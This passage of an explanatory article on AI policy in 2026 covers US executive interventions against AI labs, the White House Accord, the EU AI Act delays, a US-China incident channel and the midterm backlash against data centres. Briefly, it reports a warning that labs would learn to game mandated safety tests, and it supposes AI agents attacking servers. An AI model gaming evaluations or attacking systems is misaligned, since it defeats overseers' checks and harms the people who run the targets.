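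This intervention annoyed people on both sides. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called it the way to "crash the U.S. AI market". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both labs, supports clear regulation but said it was hard to build anything when the requirements kept changing. Officials had acted quickly and without waiting for Congress, as someone afraid of a dangerous model would want. But a lab could not know in advance what would satisfy them, and they did not have to treat the next lab the same way. A law specifying the tests would give companies more certainty, although Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that labs would learn to game them.

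Trump's public position did not change. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" when Amodei asked for a slower pace. His position is easier to reconcile with the interventions if he opposes permanent rules, including rules that would bind his own administration, more than government control of AI itself.

In the White House Accord of late September, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google agreed to voluntary principles that include working with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems do what the designers intend. The Accord includes no consequences for companies that ignore it. David Sacks had wanted the labs to restrain themselves without regulation, and he got almost exactly that. Amodei and Altman got the president to endorse outside checks, in which he had shown no interest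 before. In an ABC poll taken about two weeks later, two-thirds of respondents, including 54% of Republicans, still thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

The Federal Trade Commission may have more effect, because it can act under existing laws. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The inquiry had produced no public findings by early December.

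### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or pricing health insurance. Companies lobbied for more time, and an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, so from August 2026 the European Commission could demand information from the companies that make them and fine those that break the rules.

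Firms that embed AI got a delay, while the labs that supply them became subject to enforcement. Starting with the labs makes sense if the main danger lies in the most capable models, as Amodei and Coxon believe. Anyone who agrees with Timnit Gebru that AI is already harming job applicants and policyholders would want the firms covered first.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Neither country accepted any limit on what it builds. The channel could still be useful, because without it China might mistake a swarm of AI agents attacking its servers for an American attack.

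### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and AI helped them, though nobody knows how much. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But a voter can have several major factors, and analysts warned that many other issues shaped the result.

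Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), though counts differ between trackers. In the article's August survey of 1,000 adults on why they opposed local data centres, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

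The most direct popular vote against the AI industry had little to do with fears of losing control of AI. It could still slow AI development, because the labs need data centres. A town that refuses a data centre over its water supply has blocked a piece of that development, which the 2023 pause letter could not do. But the company can build in another state, and it will probably accept a more expensive site rather than cancel a training run.

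In Congress, the first change will probably be investigations. Committee chairs can order company executives to testify without passing a bill, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised a large number of subpoenas. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write the AI laws of California and Colorado, will both be in the House. Passing new laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Trump can veto whatever passes. Supporters of regulation would need votes from Republican senators, whose voters mostly support regulation although Trump does not.

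### The story of two camps

The press usually presented the dispute as a fight between two sides, but the sides kept changing. Coverage of Coxon's resignation set researchers against companies. A week later, Open Magazine described a "brake war" in which technology bosses wanted to slow down and Trump wanted to race. Alberto saw a "fearful industry" facing "fearless governments" and compared the two to Oppenheimer and Truman.

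These stories were useful because they showed people that AI's own developers were worried and that the speed of AI development is a choice. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a large share for a dispute about how to train software.

The stories also obscured who was funding what. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules while its president was the best-known donor to the campaign against strict ones, until his own staff made him stop. Anthropic funded candidates who wanted regulation and then had to promise changes to its own bill. In June, the government held back models that the labs wanted to sell, which would have puzzled a reader who knew only that industry feared AI and government did not.

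Most of those the law affects belong to neither camp, such as the voters who turned down data centres or a European insurer that prices health cover with a model it bought. The strictest rules will now not apply to such an insurer until December 2027.
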